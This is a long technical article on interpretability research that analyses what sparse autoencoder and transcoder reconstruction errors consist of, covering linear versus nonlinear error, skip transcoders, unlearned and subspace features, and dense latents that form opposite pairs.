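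An ordinary SAE mistake can look like linear error. Suppose a model has a single feature whose strength x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The SAE has a latent with the right direction for this feature, but the latent's threshold is too high, so it returns 0, 2 or 3 respectively.

| x | SAE's output | Error | Best linear prediction of the error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
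| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 |

The best linear prediction of the error is 4/3 − x/2. Subtracting it reduces the error's variance from 2/9 to 1/18, so the line predicts 75% of the variance. However, all of the error comes from the latent's threshold. The activations contain nothing dense, and the dictionary isn't missing a feature.

The 75% figure depends on the feature always being present. If the feature is absent on 90% of tokens and takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often on the rest, a linear map of the input can predict only about 5% of the error that the same threshold produces. A badly set threshold on a rare feature is therefore unlikely to explain a high R² by itself.

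But other failures can produce a high R² even when features are rare. A linear map can perfectly predict the error from a feature the dictionary has not learned if the feature's direction, y, is perpendicular to everything else in the activation, x. The feature's strength is then y·x, so the missing part is (y·x)y, which is linear in x. A linear map can also perfectly predict the error from the uneven shrinkage described earlier. Features overlap in real models, so the predictions would be less accurate, but these failures don't require a dense component.

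A linear map of x can also fail to predict most of a dense component. Suppose one coordinate of x is the sum of a feature with variance 9 and independent noise with variance 1, both with mean zero, and an ideal SAE returns the feature exactly and leaves out the noise. The best linear estimate of the noise is x/10, which predicts only 10% of the noise's variance because most of the variation in x comes from the feature. The other 90% counts as nonlinear error, even though the SAE worked as intended. The formula above still holds, because no linear map can separate the feature from the noise as this SAE does.

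In a comment on the LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a reader interprets Engels and colleagues as suggesting that the unpredictable half of the error consists of mistakes introduced by the SAE. That may be largely true of real SAEs, but the noise example shows that it need not be. When estimating what the error contains, Engels and colleagues assume that a linear map can't predict any of the introduced error. They acknowledge that they would overestimate the dense component if it could, as it can in the threshold example.

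### Why the test would be more informative for transcoders

The cancellation doesn't happen with a transcoder, because its target is not its input. A transcoder's error is M(x) − T(x), where M(x) is the MLP's output and T(x) is the transcoder's prediction. If L_M(x) and L_T(x) are the best linear predictions of these two outputs from the MLP's input, the nonlinear error is

[M(x) − L_M(x)] − [T(x) − L_T(x)]

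The bracket on the left is the nonlinear part of what the MLP computes, and it does not cancel. So some of the nonlinear error can be computation that the transcoder does not reproduce.

A transcoder without latents always returns the MLP's average output, so its error is M(x) minus a constant. R² is then the share of variance in the MLP's output that a linear map of its input can predict. For an SAE without latents, the error is x minus a constant, so R² is 100% for any model.

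Suppose x is again 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, an MLP returns 0, 0 and 3 respectively, and a transcoder always returns 0. The error is then 0, 0 and 3, and the best line predicts 75% of its variance, as in the SAE example. But this time the remaining 25% comes from the MLP, because the transcoder's output never changes.

A real transcoder is itself nonlinear, so the regression on its error would still mix computation the transcoder misses with error it introduces. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by running the same regression separately on the MLP's output and the transcoder's output. A much larger nonlinear part in the MLP's output than in the transcoder's would suggest missing computation, but it wouldn't show whether a few neurons or thousands performed that computation.

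Nobody seems to have published this regression for transcoders, although Google DeepMind (2025) has released some that would be suitable. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes each configuration trained with and without a linear map from the input, and the test would use the versions without one.

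### Training the linear map with the latents

A transcoder with such a map is called a skip transcoder, because the map skips the latents and connects the input directly to the output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed it in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. With TopK latents, its prediction is

T(x) = Dz + Wx + c, with z = TopK(Ex + b)

Here W is a square matrix that applies to every token, and the other terms are the same as in an ordinary transcoder. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) initializes D and W to zero and c to the average MLP output, so the transcoder begins by predicting that average for every input. Training then updates the latents and the linear map together.

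The linear map W adds few weights. In Gemma 3 4B, it would have about 6.6 million, compared with about 1.3 billion in the encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 262,000 latents.

Paulo and colleagues designed the map to overcome the limit on rank described earlier: the rank of an ordinary transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents. With the map, the Jacobian becomes

J = W + Σ d eᵀ

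The sum over active latents is the same as before. W can have full rank, so the skip transcoder can respond in every direction. But because W is the same for all inputs, it can reproduce only the part of the MLP's response that stays constant from token to token, and the latents still have to supply the rest.

McDougall and colleagues give two other reasons for including the map. MLPs may be partly linear, in which case a transcoder without the map has to use latents to imitate a linear function. A feature may also be spread across several layers, with some MLPs only passing it on, rotated or rescaled. If W handles this, the latents can represent what the layer newly computes.

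#### What the map does for reconstruction

In McDougall and colleagues' tests, adding the map reduced FVU at a given L0 for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. In the cross-layer version, each map connects a layer's MLP input only to that same layer's output. The researchers also traced a circuit in Gemma 3 1B for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which ends partway through an abbreviation. With the map, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence on the model's answer.

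Comparing transcoders with and without the map also sets a rough limit on what the missing regression could explain. Fitting a linear map to an ordinary transcoder's error and adding the predicted error to the output would create a skip transcoder with the original latents. A skip transcoder trained from the start should do at least as well, because training can adjust its latents too. If the FVU at the same L0 were 0.20 without the map and 0.15 with it, the regression could remove at most 0.05, an R² of at most 25%. The limit is rough because it assumes that training finds the best skip transcoder, and in practice training only comes close.

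The linear map also helps transcoders compete with SAEs. Ordinary transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in the comparisons described earlier, but Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, report that transcoders sometimes do worse than SAEs on reconstruction and that adding the map solves the problem.

A linear map can improve reconstruction even when the rest of the replacement is very simple. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a skip connection to their corrected neurons, the FVU fell below that of transcoders. So a few dozen neurons and two linear maps can reconstruct an MLP's output better than a transcoder with many thousands of latents. However, the skip connection did not improve the KL divergence.

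#### What the map does for interpretability

Researchers usually measure how interpretable latents are by having a language model explain each one from examples of text that activates it. A language model then uses the explanation to predict whether a new passage activates the latent (detection) or whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). Explanations that lead to more accurate predictions score higher.

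Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders of three sizes on these scores and on how much each increased the model's loss. Skip transcoders offered the best trade-off between the two. Their latents were more interpretable on average than those of SAEs, and adding the linear map improved reconstruction without lowering the scores.

However, these scores apply only to the latents. Nobody writes or tests an explanation of W, so a skip transcoder can score as well as an ordinary transcoder while leaving more of its output unexplained. The difference depends on the share of the output that comes from Wx. That share is worth reporting alongside the scores, because a transcoder could in principle lower its FVU by moving computation from readable latents into W, which people can't read.

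Paulo and Belrose trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token, for an MLP in Pythia-160M. They then asked a language model to predict each latent's strength from a written explanation of it, and replaced the real values with the predictions. They kept the linear map unchanged and left a closer analysis of it to future work. Even if the explanations had worked perfectly, the rewritten layer would still have contained a matrix of about 590,000 unexplained numbers.

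W might pass existing features on, as McDougall and colleagues suggest, or stand in for features that have no latent. It could also approximate the combined effect of many weakly active neurons, so long as this effect is roughly linear in the input. Researchers could start by splitting W into pairs of directions, one that it reads and one that it writes, and ranking the pairs by strength. If a few pairs accounted for most of W's effect, researchers could study them one at a time, as they do latents. If thousands of pairs mattered, W would be a dense, though linear, component of the transcoder.

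SAEs need a narrower version of the map, because with a full matrix an SAE could copy its input without using the latents. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel next to the latents, and Deng, Jin and colleagues built one for SAEs on the residual stream in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. Their linear map passes its input through a small number of dimensions, so it can carry only the part of the activation that lies in a few directions.

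For MLP layers, the most useful property of a skip transcoder may be the kind of error it leaves. If a linear map of the input could still predict some of the error, adding that map to W would improve the reconstruction. So once training has found the best W and c, the R² of the regression is zero on the training distribution, and all of the remaining error is nonlinear in the input, including any dense computation left in it. The remaining error can still include introduced error, such as the remainder left by a badly set threshold.

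## What is the error made of?

Splitting the error into a linear and a nonlinear part sorts it by how predictable it is, not by what caused it. Engels and colleagues also proposed a model of the causes, for SAEs on the residual stream. It assumes that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus something denser:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Here yᵢ is the direction of a feature, and wᵢ is its strength on the token, which is usually zero. An SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, but gets their directions and strengths slightly wrong. If ŷᵢ and ŵᵢ are the learned versions, the error is

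x − S(x) = Dense(x) + Σ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Σ wⱼyⱼ

The left-hand sum runs over the features the SAE has learned, and the right-hand sum runs over those it has not. The three terms are the dense component, the introduced error and the features not yet learned.

The formula shows what the error could contain, but nobody can measure the terms separately in a real model because nobody knows the true features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats dense structure as one proposed explanation of the error, alongside mistakes in fitting the dictionary.

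The terms also affect each other, because a missing feature can cause introduced error in a learned one. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors. Every mention of a dog adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the half that concern labradors also add (0, 1). A latent that points exactly along the dog direction leaves an average squared error of 0.5. One that points along (0.85, 0.53) leaves only 0.19, so training favors that direction, and the latent then adds some of the labrador direction to the reconstruction even when the dog is a poodle.

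*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this effect in general. If a feature is active only when a learned feature is active, an optimal dictionary has to mix some of it into the learned feature's latent, even if their directions are perpendicular. A feature that varies widely while the latents are off can stay in the error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that correlations between features are enough to make SAEs learn wrong directions. The features in those experiments are all single directions, so introduced error can occur without a dense component or curved features.

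### What the error's length reveals

Engels and colleagues mainly test what a vector consists of by checking whether a linear function of the activation can predict the vector's squared length. As explained in the previous section, the prediction is exact when the features are perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength.

The prediction is less accurate when a feature's strength varies, because the feature then adds the square of its strength to the squared length, which a linear prediction can't match exactly. If the strength follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1, so that it is usually 0, 1 or 2, its correlation with its own square is 3/√11, or about 0.90, which gives an R² of 82%. The paper reports this correlation as 0.73, but that is an arithmetic error, since its own formula gives 0.90. A rare feature whose activations follow an exponential distribution,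 with many weak and a few strong, would give an R² of about 75%.

Features in real models overlap, so Engels and colleagues checked the argument on an SAE's output, which is a sum of known directions. They fitted a linear function to predict the output's squared length. The dot product of the fitted weights with each latent's direction was close to that latent's average strength, as the argument implies.

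They then applied the test to both parts of the error for all 329 SAEs. The nonlinear error's length was notably harder to predict than the linear error's. They concluded that the nonlinear error is probably not a sparse sum of features, and so contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn.

However, the comparison favours the linear error because it is a linear map of the activation, Bx + b₀. If x is a sparse sum of features, so is Bx, with each direction yᵢ replaced by Byᵢ. The linear error therefore has whatever sparse structure the activation has, including features the SAE has already learned. In the earlier example of a latent with too high a threshold, the linear error came entirely from a feature that had a latent, so a good score for the linear error is not evidence that it consists of missing features.

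### Training new dictionaries on the error

A more direct way to look for features in the error is to train another SAE on it. Engels and colleagues did this for an SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. They trained one new SAE on the linear error and one on the nonlinear error, using about 100 million tokens.

The SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error had 0.59. In an automated interpretability test on 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, the latents for linear error scored about five percentage points higher.

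Both differences are small, and both new SAEs left more than half of their target unexplained, so neither part of the error looks like just a collection of features that the original SAE missed. If the linear error were mostly such features, an SAE trained on it should have done much better, although its FVU also depends on how many latents it could use.

It is also odd that an SAE trained on nonlinear error, which is supposedly just mistakes, finds latents almost as readable as the others. The identity from the previous section may explain this. Nonlinear error includes the original SAE's output with its sign reversed, so it includes the original latents, and the new SAE may relearn some of them. Comparing the directions of the new and original latents would test this.

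### Tests on data with a known answer

Engels and colleagues also tried their method on artificial activations, in which they controlled each part of the error. They used an SAE's output as the new activation, so its true features were known, and passed it through the same SAE again. They removed latents to simulate features not yet learned, added random noise to the activation to simulate a dense component, and added random noise to the SAE's output to simulate introduced error.

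The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activation, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other noise (0.10 and 0.14). From these results, the researchers suggested that the linear error of real SAEs consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

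Part of that conclusion follows from the experiment's design. Random noise added to the output is unrelated to the activation, so no linear map of the activation could predict it. But real introduced error depends on the activation, as in the threshold example. The test shows that the method works if introduced error is unpredictable, but that assumption is in doubt.

The method failed in a second experiment, where each activation was a sum of about 100 vectors drawn from 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. The researchers simulated an SAE by leaving some vectors out of the sum. They added no noise, so the nonlinear FVU should have stayed at zero, but it rose and then fell in a parabola as they removed more vectors. They attributed this to random vectors being a poor model of real activations.

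The same identity predicts the parabola. If the simulated SAE keeps every vector, its output is x, and if it keeps none, its output is zero. Both are linear functions of x, so there is no nonlinear error. In between, the output is a partial sum, and a linear map can't separate 100,000 overlapping vectors in 4,000 dimensions. Suppose the kept vectors hold a share f of the variance, and that both groups spread evenly over all directions. The best linear prediction of the output is then fx, and

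nonlinear FVU = f(1 − f)

This is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. All of this error comes from features the simulated SAE lacks. Nonlinear error can therefore consist entirely of features an SAE has not yet learned, with no dense component and no wrong latents.

The random model also gives a baseline for the linear error. In this model, the R² for predicting the error vector is 1 − f, which equals the ordinary FVU, so the error of an SAE that left a quarter of the variance unexplained would be only 25% predictable. Real errors seem to be more predictable than in the random model. The 16,000-latent SAE's error was about half predictable, and SAEs for Gemma 2 usually leave much less than half of the variance unexplained. For example, the standard SAEs trained for Gemma 2 2B in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) left 27% to 28% unexplained with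 only about 20 active latents.

The original interpretation is still right that real SAEs reproduce some directions much less well than others, and that the error is concentrated in those directions. Missing features, a dense component or uneven shrinkage could each cause this. But the claim that nonlinear error is a separate ingredient of the activation does not hold, because the size of the nonlinear error depends on how nonlinear the SAE's output is.

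### Trying to reduce the nonlinear error

The nonlinear error does not seem to come mainly from the encoder choosing the wrong latents. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions of their layer 20 SAEs and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds up a good combination of latents for each token, using exactly as many as the SAE had. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They suspect that gradient pursuit mainly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

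So a weak encoder probably explains little of the total error at this L0. We can infer less from this result about the nonlinear part, because choosing about 60 latents out of many thousands is a nonlinear operation, and even a perfect choice would leave nonlinear error by this definition.

The researchers also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into it, which include an MLP. These outputs predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer 20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but that error is partly a function of the output, so the 6% to 10% is more informative. This result suggests that SAEs sometimes capture information in one component and lose it in the next, so a sparse dictionary could capture part of the error.

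### Features that a dictionary could learn but doesn't

SAEs trained on a narrower range of text can capture some of what general SAEs leave in their error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2, using only medical questions and answers. They explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs at the same L0. For Gemma 2 9B, their error was also less linearly predictable. The paper attributes these differences to the general SAEs leaving out many specialised features that a medical SAE has room for.

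This is good evidence that unlearned features make up a substantial part of the error, at least on specialised text. But some of the gain may arise simply because a medical SAE doesn't have to use active latents for properties that all medical text shares, which leaves more of them for everything else. The nonlinear FVU was higher for the medical SAEs, and the paper interprets this as a sign that what remains is harder to capture. But a more nonlinear output would also raise it, regardless of what remained in the activation.

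A dictionary might also leave out features that occur often, if they are weak and occupy several dimensions. A commenter in a forum discussion of SAE errors suggested that the linear error might contain such features. Suppose one is present on every token, with a squared length of 0.3 spread evenly over six dimensions. Capturing it takes six active latents, each of which reduces the squared error by only 0.05. If the SAE can use only 60 latents per token, it will do better to use all of them for features that reduce the error more per latent. A linear map has no such limit, so it can recover the feature if little else varies in those six dimensions.

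The hypothesis would explain why the error is concentrated in certain directions and why a better encoder barely helps, since leaving out these features is optimal under the SAE's constraints. It also makes the distinction between an unlearned feature and a dense component less clear, because the difference depends on the number of dimensions. Someone could still study a feature with six dimensions, but one with six hundred would be dense for our purposes here. Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. One could start by counting how many directions account for most of the linear error.

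### Features that fill a subspace

A feature doesn't have to be weak for its dimensions to cause trouble. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents an SAE needs for a feature that fills a subspace of d dimensions. If at most k latents can be active for that feature, with k smaller than d, and the feature has length t, then keeping the error below ε takes at least

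N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For a four-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 3, so halving the permitted error multiplies this minimum by eight. With two active latents the exponent is 1, and the minimum only doubles. With four, the dictionary needs just four latents and makes no error at all.

The number of active latents (L0) therefore matters more than the size of the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi confirmed this using synthetic activations with known subspaces. When they reduced L0 from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction rose from about 32 to 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near eight. Reconstruction also got worse as the larger features split across more latents.

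An SAE can leave a persistent error even on data that contains only sparse features. Few features are active on any one token, but each needs more latents than the SAE has available for it. Adding latents reduces the error only slowly, and the remaining error can look as if it came from many small contributions.

If such features caused most of the error in real models, a dictionary made of subspaces should reconstruct activations better. Dalili and Mahdavi built one for the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 4,096 groups of six latents and 20 groups active on each token. They compared it with ordinary SAEs with the same numbers of total and active latents.

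The groups kept concepts together better. Absorption, in which seemingly unrelated latents represent part of a feature, fell from 21.4% in the best ordinary SAE to 8.7% on a test involving the first letters of words. But the reconstruction was worse. Replacing the activations with it preserved 98.7% of the model's performance, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for ordinary SAEs. On this scale, 0% is the model's performance with the activations set to zero.

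This is evidence against subspaces being the main source of error, but it isn't decisive, because every active group uses up six latents, even for a feature that needs only one. A dictionary that mixed single latents with groups of different sizes would be a fairer test.

### Context carried over from earlier tokens

An SAE encodes each token separately, but the context changes slowly from one token to the next. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations are strongly correlated with recent context and argues that SAEs miss structure because they treat tokens as independent. If so, some of the dense-looking error would be information about the topic or situation that the model carries from token to token.

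Luo and colleagues measured how much of the error this could explain, again on the residual stream. They took the latents that were active on an earlier token and added a small, fitted share of each to the current reconstruction. Using the immediately preceding token removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the squared error for Pythia-160M and about 0.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Going back 16 tokens in Gemma reduced the gain to about 0.02%. The effect is very small but real, since latents from unrelated documents gave no improvement.

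They also trained SAEs in which each latent's strength fades over later tokens, each with its own learned rate. Their decoder receives about 400 to 500 non-zero values per token instead of 20, but these SAEs explained no more variance than the best ordinary SAE. Both explained 73% on Gemma 2 2B, and on Pythia-160M the fading SAEs explained 93% against 94% for the ordinary one. The method from *Priors in Time*, which uses about a billion extra parameters to predict part of each activation from earlier ones, did worse at the same training budget.

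A strong correlation with the context can occur alongside a tiny effect on the error, because the residual stream already carries the context at each token. An ordinary SAE can read it there and activate the same latents again. However, the test can only recover information that a latent captured on an earlier token. If the SAE misses part of the context on every token, neither the fading latents nor the fitted correction would recover it.

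### A model in which all of the error is the dictionary's

These results concern representations, and none shows how much of a transcoder's error is computation that no sparse dictionary could reproduce. One way to study this is to remove the dense computation and measure the remaining error. *Sparse Transformer*, cited earlier for comparing transcoders with SAEs, makes this possible. In its main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons and allows exactly eight to be active on a token, so there is no weak tail.

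The researchers trained transcoders and SAEs with 8,192 latents each on the layer-2 MLP. A transcoder with eight active latents could have reproduced the MLP's output perfectly by copying its weights. The table gives the squared error, normalised by the size of the target, and the average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output direction and the closest decoder direction.

| Active latents | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder direction match | SAE direction match |
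|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4% | 6.8% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 8 (the true number) | 0.9% | 3.6% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The errors with eight and 16 active latents come from training that failed to find the right directions and thresholds, since allowing twice as many latents as there are active neurons doesn't remove them. The transcoder's error is only about 1%, which suggests that training on sparse computation can get close to the right output.

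The directions are much less accurate than the output. A cosine similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Rarely active neurons may explain some of the gap, since they contribute little to the error but count as much as any other neuron in the average similarity. Latents that mix neurons that are often active together would also produce such a gap. Either way, a small error doesn't show that a transcoder has found the units the MLP uses.

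Subtracting 1% from the error of a large model's transcoder would not necessarily leave only dense computation. The model studied here has five layers and processes only simple children's stories, and its dictionary has one latent for every neuron. A large model probably represents far more features than any dictionary has latents, so missing features alone could make the transcoder's error much bigger.

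A second experiment with the same model shows how sparse computation can come to look dense. *Sparse Transformer* trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one. The ordinary MLP had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse MLP, with no limit on how many could be active. It reproduced the sparse MLP's output with an error of 7.8%.

The researchers then checked which neurons in the small MLP tended to be active along with each original neuron. About 20 of them accounted for 80% of the activity that went with a single original neuron. Each neuron in the small MLP, in turn, drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons, often with unrelated meanings. For example, one combined original neurons for body parts with others for expressions of time.

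With eight original neurons active at once, processing a single token could therefore involve up to 160 neurons in the small MLP, or about a sixth of the layer. Someone who saw only those neurons might conclude that the computation was widely spread, although eight units are enough to describe most of it. The same could be true of the weakly active neurons in Gemma and Llama. Training a transcoder on the small MLP would show whether a dictionary can undo this mixing, because we know which eight original neurons contribute to each output.

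## Why do some latents fire on a large share of tokens?

If a signal is present on most tokens and is strong enough, a dictionary can learn a latent for it that is active on most tokens, rather than leaving the signal in its reconstruction error. Many SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. People often can't tell what these latents represent by reading the text that activates them.

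Researchers used to treat dense latents mostly as a fault of training. Anthropic wrote in an April 2025 note that its team had often assumed they were noise. But dense latents may instead reflect information that the model represents on every token, such as the token's position in its sentence, which a dictionary can capture only with latents that are nearly always on.

### Retraining without the dense directions

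The main evidence comes from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, who studied SAEs on the residual stream, mostly for Gemma 2 2B. To find out whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data, they ran this experiment at layer 25, the model's last:

1. They trained a TopK SAE and picked out its dense latents.
2. They removed from every activation the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents' directions.
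3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training doesn't get rid of dense latents. Their number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps and then stayed stable.

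So dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. This rules out a training fault that would produce them from any data, but it doesn't show that the model uses each direction as a feature. Suppose 200 unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, and each has a small positive component along the same direction. At least one of them is active on 87% of tokens (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so the activations usually have some component along that direction, and an SAE might give it a dense latent. Removing the direction would also remove the latent, even though none of the features is active on more than 1% of tokens. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures like this, and that they can't yet tell them apart from true dense features.

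An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. We should expect this if the signals are always present. If two such signals, p and q, are at right angles, latents along p + q and p − q can reconstruct them with the same number of active latents as latents along p and q. When features are sparse, p can appear without q, and latents along p + q and p − q then need two activations where a latent along p needs one. Sparsity therefore helps an SAE find the right directions for rare features but helps little with dense ones. A dense latent that looks uninterpretable may be a blend of two signals that are each easy to interpret.

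### Opposite pairs

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder direction eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the score is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If the best partner has cosine similarities of −0.95 and −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found that scores near 1 occurred only when both similarities were near −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, at several layers of Gemma 2 2B and in GPT-2. According to the workshop paper, the two latents in a pair are never active together.

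The pairs arise because a latent's strength can't be negative. If a quantity v runs from −2 to 2 along a direction d, one latent can write v·d when v is positive, but the SAE needs another latent, writing along −d, for the negative values:

v·d = ReLU(v)·d + ReLU(−v)·(−d)

Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this is the best solution for an SAE that encodes a single number x and is penalized for the total strength of its latents. When the penalty is small, the reconstruction is nearly exact, so the strengths on each token must add up to about |x − c|, where c is the learned offset. The average of that sum over all tokens is smallest when c is the median of x.

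If x takes its lowest value on more than half of all tokens, that value is the median, and one latent can cover everything above it. Otherwise x takes values on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents, one for each side. For example, suppose x takes each whole number from 1 to 10 equally often. Over ten tokens, the strengths add up to 45 with an offset of 1 and one latent, compared with 25 with an offset of 5.5 and two opposite latents.

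Each latent in the pair covers one side of the median, so neither is active on more than half of the tokens. Dorrell notes that this matches the dense latents Sun and colleagues describe, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Dorrell also considered a cluster of extreme values, which wouldn't justify a third latent because values on the same side share a direction, and dividing them between latents doesn't lower the total strength. In a simulation with ten latents available, only two became active.

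The workshop paper found that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, and the theory may also explain this. The bias has to sit at the median of every dense quantity, so it will have a component along any dense direction whose median isn't zero.

However, the proof assumes a penalty on total strength, and the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied limit the number of active latents instead. A single latent that is always on uses no more of that limit than a pair in which exactly one latent is on for each token. The pair still has an advantage if both latents can stay off near the middle of the range, where most values of a bell-shaped quantity lie. If x is normally distributed and both latents stay off within half a standard deviation of the mean, both are off on 38% of tokens, and the SAE loses only 3% of the variance. With a single latent that stayed off on the lowest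 38% of values, the SAE would lose about 12%, even with the best possible offset for those tokens.

When an SAE gains little from switching a latent off, though, a limit on the number of active latents doesn't prevent one latent from being active on almost every token. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists SAE latents that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One has an automatic label about climate change but is active on over 96% of tokens, so the label is clearly wrong for most of them. This latent also can't be half of a pair of the kind Dorrell describes. The limit of one half therefore applies to an ideal dictionary with a particular penalty, and latents in real dictionaries can exceed it.

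#### What a pair costs

A dictionary's L0 is the sum of its latents' frequencies, so a latent active on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 to it. A pair of latents that covers both sides of a dense quantity adds up to 1. With an L0 of 50, one such pair takes up 2% of the active latents on every token. Ten pairs take up 20%, leaving 40 for everything specific to the token.

Sun and colleagues' counts for layer 25 imply that about 105 of the SAE's 16,384 latents, or 0.6%, are dense. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so an average token activates more than ten of them.

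Allowing latents to take negative values would reduce the number of latents needed, but not the number active at once. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on artificial data with pairs of opposite features that never occur together. An SAE with signed latents needed one latent per pair, while an ordinary SAE needed two. But the signed latent has to be active whenever either ordinary latent would be, so L0 stays the same. A small dense channel alongside the latents, like the one Deng, Jin and colleagues built, could represent these quantities without using any active latents.

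### What the dense directions represent

Sun and colleagues studied dense latents in the SAEs Google released for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted these latents into six classes and chose an automated test and a cut-off for each.

| Class | Test for membership | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10; text at all depths |
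| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies where it barely affects the next-token scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts when it is active, with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
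| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | One pair at most layers |

**Position.** The researchers ran 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and compared each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the beginning of the text. This information is constantly useful, for example for predicting when a sentence will end. The paragraph latents did not react to artificially inserted line breaks, so they seem to follow real paragraphs. The cut-off, a rank correlation of 0.4, is fairly loose because at that level position accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ranks.

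**Context-binding latents** in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and what they respond to changes from one document to the next. In one document, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction acts as a register for whichever topic is currently active.

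To test this, they steered the model towards one latent of a pair or the other and asked a language model judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went the intended way, compared with about half if steering had no real effect. Across the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, but 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

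This fits the idea of a register. But a continuation usually stays on the topic of its prompt, so it will resemble examples from the same document more closely whatever the latent represents. The researchers also can't rule out that these latents represent something general and abstract that is hard to put into words.

The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives each possible next token a score. Some directions in the stream, the matrix's approximate nullspace, have almost no direct effect on these scores. A large component along one of them can still make the model less certain, because the model normalises the stream to a standard size before the multiplication, and the larger this component is, the more everything else shrinks. With only two possible tokens, for example, halving a score gap of 2 lowers the probability of the higher-scoring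 token from 88% to 73%.

At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents lie mostly within the ten least effective directions. Of these, 75% are dense, and those make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. When the researchers removed the direction of one such pair, the entropy of the model's predictions fell, meaning the model became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they kept the normalisation fixed, as this explanation predicts. Other latents in the class had little effect on entropy, and their purpose is still unknown.

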